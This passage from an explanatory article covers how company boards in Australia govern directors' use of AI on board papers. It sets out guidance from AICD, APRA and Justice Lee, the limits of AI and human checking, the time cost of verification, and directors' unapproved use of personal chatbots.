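None of the bank rules apply to a manufacturer, but AICD's guide does cover ordinary companies. Besides public chatbots and unread papers, its red flags include directors who use AI to do managers' jobs, AI-generated minutes that no human has reviewed, and AI tools used to make up for bad board papers. If a director has to use AI to find the Northfield fee because the paper left it out, the board should also tell the managers to improve their papers. AICD based the guide on interviews and offers it as a starting point for discussion, not as proven practice.

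Bolton's article appeared on AICD's website in August 2026 under a headline about "three guardrails for directors". The guardrails come from Craig Emery, company secretary of the telecoms company Telstra, and are not AICD policy. In *AI governance*, published on the same site the following month, the corporate lawyer Lumsden (2026) lists four things that boards need to know about the AI behind their information: its purpose, its validation, any exceptions or human overrides, and who is accountable for it.

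APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, issued a letter about AI in April 2026. Lander & Rogers quote the regulator's warning that "AI adoption is moving fast, but governance maturity is lagging". This suggests that the regulator is watching, but it doesn't help a board decide what to check.

The closest thing to a judge's list of requirements comes from a wage dispute. Managers at McDonald's restaurants in Australia allege that they were not paid for work before and after their shifts. The relevant records are scattered across many systems, and lawyers told the court that sorting such records had involved "vast" expense in earlier cases. In *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)*, Justice Lee (2026), who also decided the Star case, ordered the two sides to consult technology experts about using AI to sort the records and to report back. He set four requirements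 for any AI process but did not choose a tool or lay down a procedure. The requirements overlap heavily with the other lists.

| Source | Protect information | Trace answers | Test the output | Keep people responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICD | Vetted, private tools | Rules for keeping prompts and answers | Test tools before live use and verify results | Directors read the papers and question managers |
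| Emery, quoted by Bolton | Trusted environments | Directors can see where information comes from | Directors can validate it | Judgment stays with people |
| Lumsden | Not among the four points | An audit trail | Known tests, assumptions and limits | Someone owns the system |
| Justice Lee | Protect privileged and confidential material | Outputs lead back to primary records | People can test and correct outputs | Appropriate human supervision |

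His ruling covers how one lawsuit is run and does not define directors' duties, so a board does not break the law just by ignoring the four requirements. But the task in that lawsuit is much like preparing a board pack, because both involve reducing a mass of records to something people can use. Tracing is probably the most valuable of the four, because the lawyer can't test the "no fee" sentence without knowing which document it came from.

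Protecting information and tracing answers can conflict. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales deletes board papers from its AI adviser after each meeting, according to AICD. This limits what a hacker could steal, but it may also make it harder to find out which version of a paper the adviser used when it gave a wrong answer. A company can avoid most of this problem by keeping a separate, secure list of the documents loaded for each meeting.

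### Where the checks fail

A second AI model can review many claims without a lapse in attention and costs almost nothing, but it can miss errors that come from files it shares with the first model. Suppose a year's board papers contain 1,000 AI-generated claims, of which 20 are false, ten because the model misread the right document and ten because it had the wrong document. A second model with the same files might catch nine of the misreadings but none of the other errors, leaving 11 false claims. The Federal Reserve warns of a similar problem in banks, where shared data or assumptions can make several models fail together. Getting fresh copies from the legal department would help with the wrong documents, but switching to another developer's model would not.

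The second model will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 980 true claims, the reviewer will see about 29 false alarms alongside nine real errors. A reviewer who finds that three flags in four are mistaken may stop taking them seriously.

People get tired too, especially when they read page after page without finding anything wrong. If the lawyer doing the spot check of ten random claims overlooked half of the false claims she read, her chance of catching at least one would fall from 44 to 24 per cent. No one seems to have measured how quickly people who review board papers lose concentration. Professional review can fail, as it did when reviewers at Deloitte and at Sullivan & Cromwell missed invented sources. A company could test its own reviewers by planting five false claims in a practice paper and counting how many they find.

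Checking can also use up the time that AI saved. If AI cuts the time needed to draft the factory paper from eight hours to three, and each check takes ten minutes, thirty checks would use up the five hours saved.

| Claims checked | Time needed | What is left of the five hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 27 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
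| 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | Nothing, with a loss of 1 hour 40 minutes |

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because managers also make mistakes and someone should check their unaided drafts. But it is another reason to check the decisive claims first. In this example, 40 minutes of checking would prevent a £4 million mistake and keep most of the saving.

### Bans and shadow use

If a board bans directors from using AI on its papers, a director who has to read 220 pages quickly may use a personal chatbot account without telling anyone. Some of the companies in AICD's research prohibit outside AI tools altogether. Others have an approved system that directors can't easily get into, for example because they don't have a company email address, and this may also lead directors to use their own accounts. Bloch told Bolton that such shadow use is the mistake she sees directors make most often.

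It is also hard for a chair to find out how many directors use AI to summarise papers. Nicholas Davis, who studies technology at the University of Technology Sydney, told Bolton that when he discusses AI with a group of leaders, somebody announces that they would never use it to summarise a paper, and those who have already admitted doing so become defensive. A chair who asks each director in front of the others will probably underestimate how many do it.

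Lander & Rogers argue that companies should give directors a secure tool that makes following the rules easier than breaking them. Telstra, for example, built an AI agent for its board and required every director to complete training, including on how to evaluate the agent's answers, before getting access. Emery says that Telstra's directors did not use AI in their work for the company before they had access to the agent. He may be right, but a company secretary can't see whether directors use AI at home.

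Providing an approved AI tool could plausibly reduce directors' use of unapproved ones, since a ban leaves them with just as much to read. But no study seems to have compared unapproved use on boards that ban AI with unapproved use on boards that provide it. Providing a tool may also lead directors who would otherwise have read the papers to read only a summary. A sensible policy would therefore cover particular uses as well as particular tools. It might let a director ask which pages mention termination fees, require the director to read those pages before voting, and keep legal advice out of the tool unless the company's lawyers agree. The company could survey directors anonymously before it introduces the tool and again six months later, asking how often they use private AI accounts and how much of the board pack they read themselves.
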